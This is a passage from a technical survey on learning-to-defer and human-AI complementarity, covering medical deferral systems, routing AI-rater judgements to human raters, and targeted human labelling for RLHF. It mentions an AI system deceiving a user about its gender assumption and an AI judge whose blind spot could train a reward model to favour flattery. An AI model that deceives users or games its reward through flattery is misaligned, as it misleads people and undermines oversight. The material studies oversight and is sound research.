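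Suppose a range of scores just above the threshold contains 3% of healthy women and 2% of women with cancer, and radiologists would clear 80% of the healthy women in that range and 30% of those with cancer. Deferring these women raises specificity by 2.4 points and lowers sensitivity by 0.6 points. This trade-off is worthwhile at $\lambda=0.5$ but not at $\lambda=0.9$. Below the threshold, the same comparison applies to the patients whom the clinician would flag.

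The British test set contained mammograms from 2012 to 2015 of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

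Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model was less reliable.

On 7,074 breast exams from New York, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half as many human readings. However, the test set had only about 30 cancers, and the label "cancer" required a positive biopsy within 120 days. Women whom the radiologist cleared would rarely have had a biopsy that soon, so most missed cancers were probably labeled healthy. This problem of selective labels is smaller in the British data, because the 39 months of follow-up include the next routine screening.

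The tuberculosis data don't have this problem. All 23,954 people, from three screening centres in Dhaka, had both a chest X-ray and a genetic test for the disease. With three of five commercial models, deferring to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points and lowered sensitivity by at most half a point. This required one human reading for every three or four people. With the two strongest models, CoDoC only traded sensitivity for specificity. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues tuned the deferral ranges directly on the test data, CoDoC hardly improved on those two models. No rule based on the confidence score alone could have improved on them much, but a rejector that also used the X-ray might have.

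All these results are retrospective. Dvijotham and colleagues combined existing readings with model scores, and no clinician received a case from CoDoC. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical in its announcement of the work. In real use, radiologists would read a third as many mammograms, and would probably know that the model had referred them. Dvijotham and colleagues write that prospective studies must confirm the benefit. Also on test sets, a later system for staging liver fibrosis reduced the need for radiologists by 74% to 92% (*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, 2025).

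### When people know that the model deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people's accuracy depends on what they know about the deferral. Participants judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. The model was right on 97.2% of images and a single volunteer on 96.1%. The system deferred about 1% of images.

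Each participant labelled 80 photographs that the model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. Participants were significantly more accurate when they were told only that the model had deferred.

The choice of photographs partly explains why the prediction didn't help. Bondi and colleagues picked equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind, so the prediction was right half the time and carried no information, but in the practice round the model had been right on nine examples out of ten. The experiment is good evidence against showing predictions on cases where the model does no better than chance, but a more accurate prediction might help. The effect on the whole system is also small, because only 1% of images are deferred and a 10-point gain on those adds 0.1 points overall.

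Telling people about the deferral can also do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who made every decision themselves, while a model withheld its output on some cases. Withholding the output partly offset the harm from inaccurate output. But clinicians who were told that the model was withholding its output made significantly more false negative errors, which can leave ill patients untreated.

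Another user study, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), had results more favourable to deferral. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, the participants performed better and were more satisfied when an AI system delegated work to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation.

If the message changes people's accuracy, a rejector trained on their earlier answers can make the wrong choice. Suppose that, on some type of case, a model is right 88% of the time and a doctor's stored answers are right 90% of the time, so the system defers these cases. If the doctor's accuracy falls to 86% after a note that the model has deferred, each deferral lowers the expected accuracy by 2 points instead of raising it, and the stored answers don't show the drop. To avoid this, one would have to collect $m$ from people working under the conditions planned for the finished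 system.

### Measuring the effect of deferral in a running system

Once a system is in use, its own records show how experts perform on deferred cases. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, explain how to estimate the causal effect of deferring, which is the difference between the expert's result and the one the model would have achieved on the same case. If the organisation can still run the model on deferred cases, the average effect is

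$$\tau=P(m=y\mid r(x)=1)-P(h(x)=y\mid r(x)=1).$$

In the invented workload with case types A, B and C, the expert is right on 81.8% of the deferred cases and the model would have been right on 72%, so $\tau$ is 9.8 points. The system's overall accuracy rises by half as much, 4.9 points, because it defers half of the cases.

Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods, again with stored human answers. On CIFAR-10H, the photographs with crowdworkers' labels, the best method at 90% coverage raised accuracy on the deferred images by 26.5 points, or about 2.7 points over all images. On a set of galaxy images, where the model was better than people, deferral reduced accuracy when coverage was below 70%. On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points, while the smaller gains for female patients were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues'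 conclusion that deferral benefited only the men is too strong, because a real gain for the women could easily fail to reach significance in a test set of this size.

Sometimes the comparison is not available for each deferred case. An outside auditor may have no access to the model's unused answers. A hospital that has handed some patients to a model may want to know how doctors would have done on those patients, whom no doctor diagnosed. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose the system defers when a score $k$ reaches $\kappa$. The effect at the cut-off is

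$$\tau_\kappa=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}P(\text{system right}\mid k)-\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}P(\text{system right}\mid k).$$

If experts are right on 86% of cases just above the cut-off and the model is right on 80% of those just below, deferral improves accuracy by about 6 percentage points there. Lowering the cut-off slightly would then improve overall accuracy, if the experts have time for the extra cases. When the score ranks cases correctly by the expert's advantage, $\tau_\kappa$ is the shadow price of the expert's capacity. It does not describe cases far from the cut-off.

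The method requires true labels on both sides of the cut-off and at least the order of the scores. It assumes that neither party's accuracy would jump at the cut-off if that party decided all the cases there. Data can contradict this assumption but cannot prove it. The method also assumes that deferring one case does not affect the result of another, which fails if experts tire, as in the simulations of fatigue described earlier. Finally, it needs many cases near the cut-off. On the real data sets, most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

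In a running system, both estimates would measure how well people do on cases they know the model has deferred. Palomba and colleagues could not measure this in their experiments, because the people in their data had labelled every case without a deferral system.

### When the model and the expert each know half

Even a perfect choice between two answers can waste information. Punzi and colleagues also describe closer forms of collaboration, in which people and machines exchange information. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give a simple example of what deferral can lose. The model knows one binary fact about a patient, $x_1$, such as a summary of vital signs. The expert knows another, $x_2$, such as the patient's spoken medical history. The two facts together determine which of four equally common labels is correct:

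| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | True label | Labels the model considers possible | Labels the expert considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 |

Each party has to guess between two labels and is right half of the time. Any rejector that uses $x_1$ therefore gives the system 50% accuracy, however many patients it defers. If the two guess independently, both are wrong on a quarter of patients, so even a rejector that always picked a correct guess when there was one would reach only 75%. Only one label is consistent with both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a second model that receives $x_1$ from the records and $x_2$ from the expert is right every time.

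In "learning to ask", the expert supplies information $z$ to this second model, $g(x,z)$, instead of making the decision. The information can be a test result, a written report or the expert's own prediction. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which $g$ simply repeats that prediction. Since each question takes the expert's time, Pugnana and colleagues limit the share of cases on which the system may ask. For plain errors, their optimal rule is to ask when

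$$P(h(x)\neq y\mid x)-P(g(x,z)\neq y\mid x)\;>\;\tau.$$

The second probability is an average over the expert's possible answers, because the system must decide before it receives the actual one. The rule has the same form as the rule for a cap on deferrals, with the second model replacing the expert and $\tau$ acting as the shadow price.

In the example with four labels, if the system is allowed to ask about 20% of the patients, it can pick them at random because the gain is the same for every patient. Asking about them raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, while deferring them would leave it at 50%.

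One can train such a system by first training $g$ and then treating its answers as the expert's predictions in an existing deferral loss. Pugnana and colleagues also propose a loss for training both models and the selection rule together. This loss is realizable-consistent, but they have not shown that it is Bayes-consistent.

They tested both approaches on about 4,400 chest X-rays that at least three physicians had each read for four conditions. When a simulated physician said only whether the patient was healthy, asking worked no better than deferring. When the system instead received the share of physicians who saw each condition, accuracy was up to about 5 points higher than under deferral. This comparison gave asking an advantage, because the shares combine the opinions of several physicians, while the deferral system had one simulated physician. The largest gain came when the system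 asked for input on 90% of the images, which saves physicians little time.

### Correcting the expert's answer

An expert who is wrong in a predictable way can still be worth asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, from October 2026, gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with a variance of 1 around that bias, so their mean squared error is $3^2+1=10$. If the system's own error is 4 and each query adds a penalty of 1, using the forecast unchanged gives a total loss of 11, so the system should not ask. If the system subtracts 3 degrees from the forecast, the error falls to 1 and the total loss to 2, so it should ask every day.

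The final prediction has the form

$$\hat y=m+C\big(m-h(x)\big).$$

The system chooses the correction function $C$ before it requests the expert's answer, then applies it to the difference between that answer and its own. In the experiments, $C$ is a polynomial of degree three, so it can remove a constant bias and shrink large disagreements. For example, with $C(d)=-1-0.5d$, the system corrects an expert forecast of 21 degrees to 17 when its own forecast is 15.

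At first the system corrects an expert's answers poorly, so a useful expert can seem not worth asking. If it stops asking, it gets no more answers from which to improve the correction. The algorithm therefore calculates how much of the past loss could come from corrections it was still learning, and favours experts whose loss might still turn out to be low. For a new expert, it can start from a correction learned from all the others, then rely more on the expert's own record if that predicts better. Its regret against a benchmark that knows the best expert and correction for each case grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T\log(T+1)$. In four tests, the method had lower total loss, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

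The proof assumes that the system receives the true outcome after every decision, whether or not it consulted the expert. This is reasonable for weather forecasts, but not for settings where the expert's answer is the only evidence of the truth. The proof also assumes that past errors predict future ones in a known way. This assumption could fail if a doctor noticed that the system always lowered their estimates and started to raise them.

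### Choosing what the expert sees

The system can also decide what information to give the expert. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let it pick an expert $j$ and a source of advice $k$ together, before it has seen the advice. The expert then makes the final decision. With a fee $\beta_j$ for the expert and $\gamma_k$ for the source, the system looks for the lowest value of

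$$\beta_j+\gamma_k+P(\text{expert }j\text{ errs with source }k\mid x).$$

One option is to give no advice, which adds nothing to the loss. Suppose expert A errs on 20% of cases alone and 18% with the patient's full record, while expert B errs on 25% alone and 5% with the record. Obtaining the record adds 0.05 to the loss, and consulting either expert adds nothing. Without the record, A has the lower expected loss, at 0.20. With it, B does, at 0.10. The system should therefore send the case and the record to B, although ordinary deferral would choose A.

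Montreuil and colleagues proved that one seemingly natural surrogate, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source of advice, is inconsistent. Suppose the first expert's expected loss is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. When both factors are exponential, the surrogate ranks each expert by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are that expert's expected losses without and with advice. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second because the first does badly with advice, even though it would never have given the first expert advice.

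Their own method uses one expert without advice as a reference. It estimates the error of every other combination separately for cases the reference gets right and cases it gets wrong. If the reference errs on 20% of cases, and another combination errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, that combination's overall error is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=20\%$. Cases with missing advice still contribute to the estimate because the reference's result is available for every training case. On a fact-checking task and a task about buying sensitive data, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee. These results come from development data, which Montreuil and colleagues also used to choose the reference expert.

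The training data are easier to collect from models than from people. Even when some advice is missing, every expert must predict every case once without advice and once more with each source of advice obtained. With five experts and three sources, training with all the advice takes 20 predictions per case. A model can answer the same case repeatedly with different information, but a doctor who has read the full record can't then judge the patient without that knowledge.

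## 2025 to 2026: dividing the rating of AI outputs between AI raters and people

AI developers need large numbers of judgements about their systems' outputs, such as whether a statement is accurate or whether an agent's plan is safe. They use these judgements to evaluate and monitor their systems and to train new ones. An AI rater, a model that judges other models' outputs, is cheap to run but may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. People make different mistakes, but there are too few people to check every output. This is a deferral problem in which $x$ is the output to judge, $y$ the correct judgement, $h$ the AI rater and $m$ a person's rating. The AI rater is often more accurate on average, so deferring to people helps only if the deferral system can find the cases where people do better.

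### Fact-checking with a confidence threshold

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers the company's chatbot had given users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers served as the truth. The AI rater, a Gemini model fine-tuned for the task, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence and gave a verdict with reasons.

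The AI rater checked each sentence 50 times. A program discarded attempts in the wrong format, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of remaining attempts that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. This confidence is never below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts.

The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They rated the same sentences without help, on average 5.5 people per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority rating 80.6%, against 87.7% for the AI rater. The combined system kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the human majority. This deferred 280 sentences, or 14.6%. The middle row below follows from the other two:

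| Sentences | AI rater right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 280 deferred | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| 1,638 kept | about 92% | about 82% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The gain in accuracy is the share of deferred sentences times the human advantage on them:

$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(0.713-0.605)=0.016.$$

This raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct labels. At the raters' average speed of 25 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences took about 61 hours, or about two hours for each additional correct label.

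The rule doesn't take human accuracy into account, but it worked because people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was uncertain about. The AI's low confidence therefore indicated both that it was more likely to be wrong and that people were more likely to do better.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they measured the result on, which they call a key limitation. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. But the system beat the AI rater over a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

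### Evidence without a verdict

The AI rater might still help people with the deferred sentences, even though it was less accurate than they were. To test this, Jain and colleagues divided new sessions among ten separate groups of raters. One group worked alone and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences for three of the groups:

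| Shown to raters | AI rater right | AI rater wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row rather than reported. Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning usually went along with them, which improved accuracy when the AI was right and seriously reduced it when the AI was wrong. Showing raters only the search results and quotations, so that they had to reach their own conclusion, was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts were 64.9% accurate, slightly below those working alone, perhaps because they had to read so much text.

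Jain and colleagues then collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%.

Practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%, because the unassisted ratings came from the first round, while the evidence-assisted round was open to people who had taken part before. By a later round, individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. A system that deferred to these practised raters reached 90.3% without assistance and with fewer ratings per sentence. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A deferral rule and a form of assistance that suit new raters may therefore need changing within months.

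### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of judgements, using 3,957 items from eight data sets. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. 416 people from Prolific gave 35,613 judgements, three per item without assistance and three with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer. The main AI rater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other was Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

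Let $A=1$ if the AI is right on an item and $H=1$ if the human answer is right. Shi and colleagues define the opportunity $\Omega$ and the risk $R$ as

$$\Omega=P(H=1,A=0),\qquad R=P(H=0,A=1).$$

The opportunity is the share of items on which the human answer would correct an AI error. The risk is the share on which it would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. For Sonnet and unassisted people, the four possible outcomes were:

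| | Human answer right | Human answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% (risk) |
| AI wrong | 12.7% (opportunity) | 22.0% |

Sonnet was therefore right on 65.3% of items and people on 62.5%. Perfect routing, which picks a right answer whenever either source gives one, would score $65.3+12.7=78.0\%$. In general, its gain over the better of the two sources is the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$.

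A real router improves on the AI only if it gains more points from the opportunity cell than it loses from the risk cell. If it sends people 60% of the items in the opportunity cell and 40% of those in the risk cell, it gains $0.6\times12.7-0.4\times15.5=1.4$ points overall. Sending every item to people would lose 2.8 points.

The possible gain from dividing the rating depends on how much the raters' errors overlap. If people and Sonnet erred independently, people would correct Sonnet on $0.625\times0.347=21.7\%$ of items, not 12.7%. The errors of two AI models overlap even more. On the test items, perfect routing between Sonnet and Gemini would reach 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for either model paired with people. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight data sets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall.

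However, the opportunity includes lucky guesses, so a large one does not prove that people know something the AI doesn't. About half of the items have only two possible answers. Suppose an AI is right on 65.3% of such questions and its partner tosses a coin. The coin toss will give the right answer on half of the AI's errors, so the opportunity is 17.4% and perfect routing would score 82.7%, which is higher than the score with real people. No router could achieve this, since nothing distinguishes the items on which the coin toss is right. Errors in the reference answers can also create false opportunities, and Shi and colleagues accepted data sets with up to 10% wrong labels.

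### Routing on 3,957 items

Shi and colleagues compared several measures of the AI's confidence, including its stated confidence and the agreement among five answers. They tried three routing rules. The first used the human answer when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, and the second used whichever answer had the higher confidence. The third used both confidence scores to predict whether each source was right. They fitted the rules on training items and tested them on other items.

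Across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source, whether that was the AI or people. The comparison favours routing because Shi and colleagues used the rule that did best on the test items for each combination. However, the better source could be the AI on one data set and people on another, which makes it harder for routing to match.

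Across all test items, choosing the more confident answer raised accuracy slightly, from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. But this rule needs a human answer to every item, so it saves no human time. The threshold rule, which can be applied before anyone looks at the item, reached 67.8%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

### Calibrated confidence that does not help

Calibration is not enough to find errors. Suppose an AI rater is right on 65% of items and reports 65% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. The usual way to correct calibration is to rescale all scores with one increasing function. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

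The area under the ROC curve, also used in the chest X-ray experiments, here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. It was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Agreement among the human raters separated right from wrong human answers slightly less well, at 0.64.

Pooling data sets can make an AI's confidence scores look better than they are. If an AI is right on 90% of items in one data set and 40% in another, it can be well calibrated overall just by recognising which data set an item comes from. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 0.04 and 0.09 across all items, but the gap within individual data sets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

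Sonnet also made some errors with full confidence. On unsafe household tasks, it often answered all five times that the robot should go ahead. People would have corrected 39 of these errors, but the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer each time.

Even a score that finds the AI's errors doesn't help if people fail on the same items. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited through Prolific. The tasks included science questions, long texts, fact-finding and detecting deception. On 952 test items, the AI was right on 68.9% and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, which is far too small a difference for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the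 AI wrong on 8.9% of items.

Xu and colleagues also examined the 122 test items on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on only 37.7% of them, so low confidence was a sign of difficult items. But the human majority was right on 35.2%, so deferring all of these items to people would have made the system slightly worse. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people outperformed the AI by nearly 11 points on the uncertain items. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

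### When assistance removes corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about, and the rater completed or edited the rest. Overall human accuracy changed little. It was 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

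These averages hide a large change in who made which errors. With the list of answers, human accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The opportunity, which is this accuracy multiplied by the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong, fell from 12.7% to 7.1%. The accuracy of perfect routing therefore fell from 78.0% to 72.4%. With Gemini's smaller questions, the opportunity fell from 13.2% to about 8.0%, even though people became more accurate overall.

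In one example, an AI system gave a user an answer that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. The assisted raters chose from a list that included both the correct explanation and a rationale for calling the message truthful, and two of the three chose the latter. Across the deception data set, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the list included the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The smaller questions also left people little to do on some tasks, such as questions about cultural knowledge, where Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

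The effect could matter for safety, because people rejected 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe robot plans without assistance, but 81.2% with the list of answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Shi and colleagues did not establish that raters were assigned to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The assistants also lacked the web search that the AI raters had on two data sets, which probably made the assistance worse there.

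Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their individual accuracy on the low-confidence items from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Their method of dividing tasks into smaller questions got none of the 17 low-confidence deception items right. The AI's questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the other AI system was behaving suspiciously.

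### Why fact-checking went better

Rishub Jain, one of the two first authors of the fact-checking study, also led the other two, so the contrast is not between rival groups. The designs differed in several ways at once:

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking single sentences | Eight data sets in the routing tests | Eight safety-related data sets |
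| AI rater | Fine-tuned for the task | General model | General models |
| Human answer | Majority of about 5.5 | Majority of three | Most common of three |
| Main confidence signal | Agreement among about 33 attempts | Average stated confidence over 20 answers | Several, with up to five answers |
| Threshold chosen on | Evaluation items | Separate items | Separate items |
| Prediction of human accuracy | None | From people's stated confidence | From confidence, and from the question for one small model |

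The confidence signal in the fact-checking study was unusually good. The 280 deferred sentences were 14.6% of the total but contained about 47% of the AI's errors. Many attempts by a model trained for one task probably measure doubt more finely than five answers from a general model. People could also search the web for evidence, which may explain why their accuracy held up where the AI was unsure. Searching gives people information of their own, whereas people judging a transcript for deception may see nothing that the AI has not already read.

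The two broader studies used raters from the general public for tasks that included graduate-level science and long agent transcripts, and specialists might have offered more corrections. But the choice of raters doesn't explain all of the difference in results, because the fact-checking study also recruited from Prolific and did not select for fact-checking skill.

According to the advantage rule for limited expert time, a router should rank items by how much better people would do than the AI, so it has to predict human accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They trained a probe, a simple predictor that takes the model's internal state after it has read the question, to estimate the human advantage before anyone answers. Routing with the probe did slightly better than either the model or people alone on two of the eight data sets. Over all the test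 items, however, it sent 95.8% to people and produced only 13 more correct answers than sending every item to people, a gain of about 0.4 points.

This test was limited because the probe was trained on only 794 questions, had no training examples from two of the data sets, and was paired with a model that was much weaker than people on some tasks. General rules about human strengths did no better. Shi and colleagues gave another model written guidance based on patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as that people are better at recognising everyday fraud. Averaged over the data sets, this model's routing was 1.1 points less accurate than using the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

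## 2025 to 2026: allocating expert labels while a model is trained

Developers who train a new model on judgements of AI outputs commonly start with comparisons. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a label records which is better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a network that learns to give better answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. When people provide the labels, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model.

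As in the previous section, the AI judge that labels most comparisons is the model and a human labeller is the expert. Each comparison is a case, an error is a wrong label in the training set, and capacity is the time people can spend labelling. If the aim is to maximise the number of correct labels, the rule for limited expert time and its shadow price still apply, so people should label the comparisons where their advantage over the judge is largest.

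However, labels can take very different amounts of time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how a team built a large set of comparisons with fewer than 20 annotators, with people checking only a couple of per cent of the final pool. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. When times vary this much, it is better to rank comparisons by advantage per minute. A 15-point advantage on a comparison that takes 30 seconds yields 0.30 extra correct labels a minute, while a 55-point advantage on one that takes 5 minutes yields only 0.11.

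### 10,000 comparisons and 500 expert labels

Suppose an AI judge has labelled 10,000 comparisons, and people have time to label 500 of them. All labels take equally long, and the figures are invented:

| Comparisons | Judge's confidence | Judge right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ordinary | 0.96 | 97% | 97% |
| 200 in a blind spot | 0.96 | 40% | 95% |
| 800 hard | 0.60 | 60% | 75% |

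The judge gets 710 labels wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated, since it is right on 95.8% of the 9,200 comparisons with confidence 0.96 and on 60% of the others. Routing by confidence sends 500 hard comparisons to the experts and fixes $500\times0.15=75$ labels in expectation, after subtracting the right labels that experts replace with wrong ones. If the developers knew which comparisons were in the blind spot, they could fix

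$$200\times0.55+300\times0.15=155.$$

The developers can't use the confidence score to find the 200, and nobody knows the correct answers to comparisons that no expert reviews. The developers could check a random sample of 100 confident comparisons and reweight the results to estimate the judge's accuracy. But the sample would contain only about two comparisons from the blind spot, with an 11% chance of containing none. The judge would be wrong on about one of those two and about three of the other 98, so the errors would hardly reveal a pattern.

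These checks also use labels that would otherwise have fixed about 14 more errors among the hard comparisons. If the checks revealed the blind spot, the developers could fix about 140 labels in total instead of 75. The checks are therefore worthwhile if the chance of recognising the blind spot exceeds about 17%. That chance would be higher if the developers knew where to look. If they suspected a group of 2,000 comparisons that contained the whole blind spot, 100 checks within that group would find about ten.

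Counting wrong labels understates how much the blind spot matters. Suppose the worse answer in each of the 200 blind-spot comparisons flatters the user. The judge gets 60% of them wrong, so a reward model trained on its labels could learn to score flattery higher. Most labels on the hard comparisons are right, so if the errors there are random, a reward model with enough data may still learn the right preference. About 37 expert labels in the blind spot would be enough to make most of the labels there right, and further expert labels might add less.

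The argument for the shadow price therefore no longer holds exactly. It adds up independent gains from each case, but in training, the value of one label depends on the others. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) exploits this dependence by using a simple predictor to extend a small number of labels to other comparisons. In a small test with four annotators, one version of the resulting model did better than a model trained on 50,000 labels, a hundred times as many.

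### RLTHF step by step

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to look for the judge's mistakes. The name is short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method works as follows:

1. An AI judge, GPT-4o in the main test, labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. The reward gap of a comparison is the score of the answer the judge chose minus the score of the one it rejected. The method ranks all comparisons from the largest gap to the smallest.
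3. The method looks for two sharp bends in the curve of ranked gaps. Before the first, the "elbow", the reward model strongly agrees with the judge and most labels are right. After the second, the "knee", labels are most often wrong. The "reflection point" lies further down, where the gap is as far below zero as it is above zero at the elbow.
4. Past the reflection point, the method reverses the judge's labels without asking anyone. People start labelling at the reflection point.
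5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on AI labels from well above the knee. The method then ranks the comparisons again and repeats the process.

For example, if the gap at the elbow is 3, the reward model estimates a 95% chance that the chosen answer is better. At the reflection point, the gap is −3 and the estimated chance is 5%, so the method treats the label as a mistake.

Two settings control the retraining. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human label appears in the training set, normally four. The back-off ratio determines how far above the knee the AI labels must lie. A high back-off ratio gives cleaner but less varied data, so the method starts at 60% and lowers it to 10% in later rounds. In a test with the weaker judge GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without amplification and back-off, accuracy reached only 75.8%,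 because the judge's many mistakes outweighed the few corrections.

The tests used two public data sets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 comparisons of replies from an AI assistant, and TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons of summaries. Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a random quarter of each data set and then used the final reward model to label the whole set. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the full data set, or about 9,700 comparisons. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%.

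They then trained a small language model on each set of labels with DPO. Another AI judge compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO. The trained model won this often, in per cent:

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| AI judge, random comparisons relabelled | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human labels | 55.7 | 60.2 |

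On this basis, Xu and colleagues claim to match full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the effort. Their method leads full annotation by about two points, and with 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Its advantage over random relabelling on HH-RLHF is much clearer.

### Where the human labels came from

The human labels in these tests came from the public data sets and were not collected for the tests. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth, as the experts' corrections and as the baseline of full human annotation.

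Each correction therefore drew on all the human labels, although the method counted it as one label. Labels that agree with one reward model are probably also easier for another to learn. By this standard, the original annotators were right on only 75% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and 80% in TL;DR, close to RLTHF's starting accuracies. If those annotators had made the corrections, they might have been about as accurate, on average, as the AI judge.

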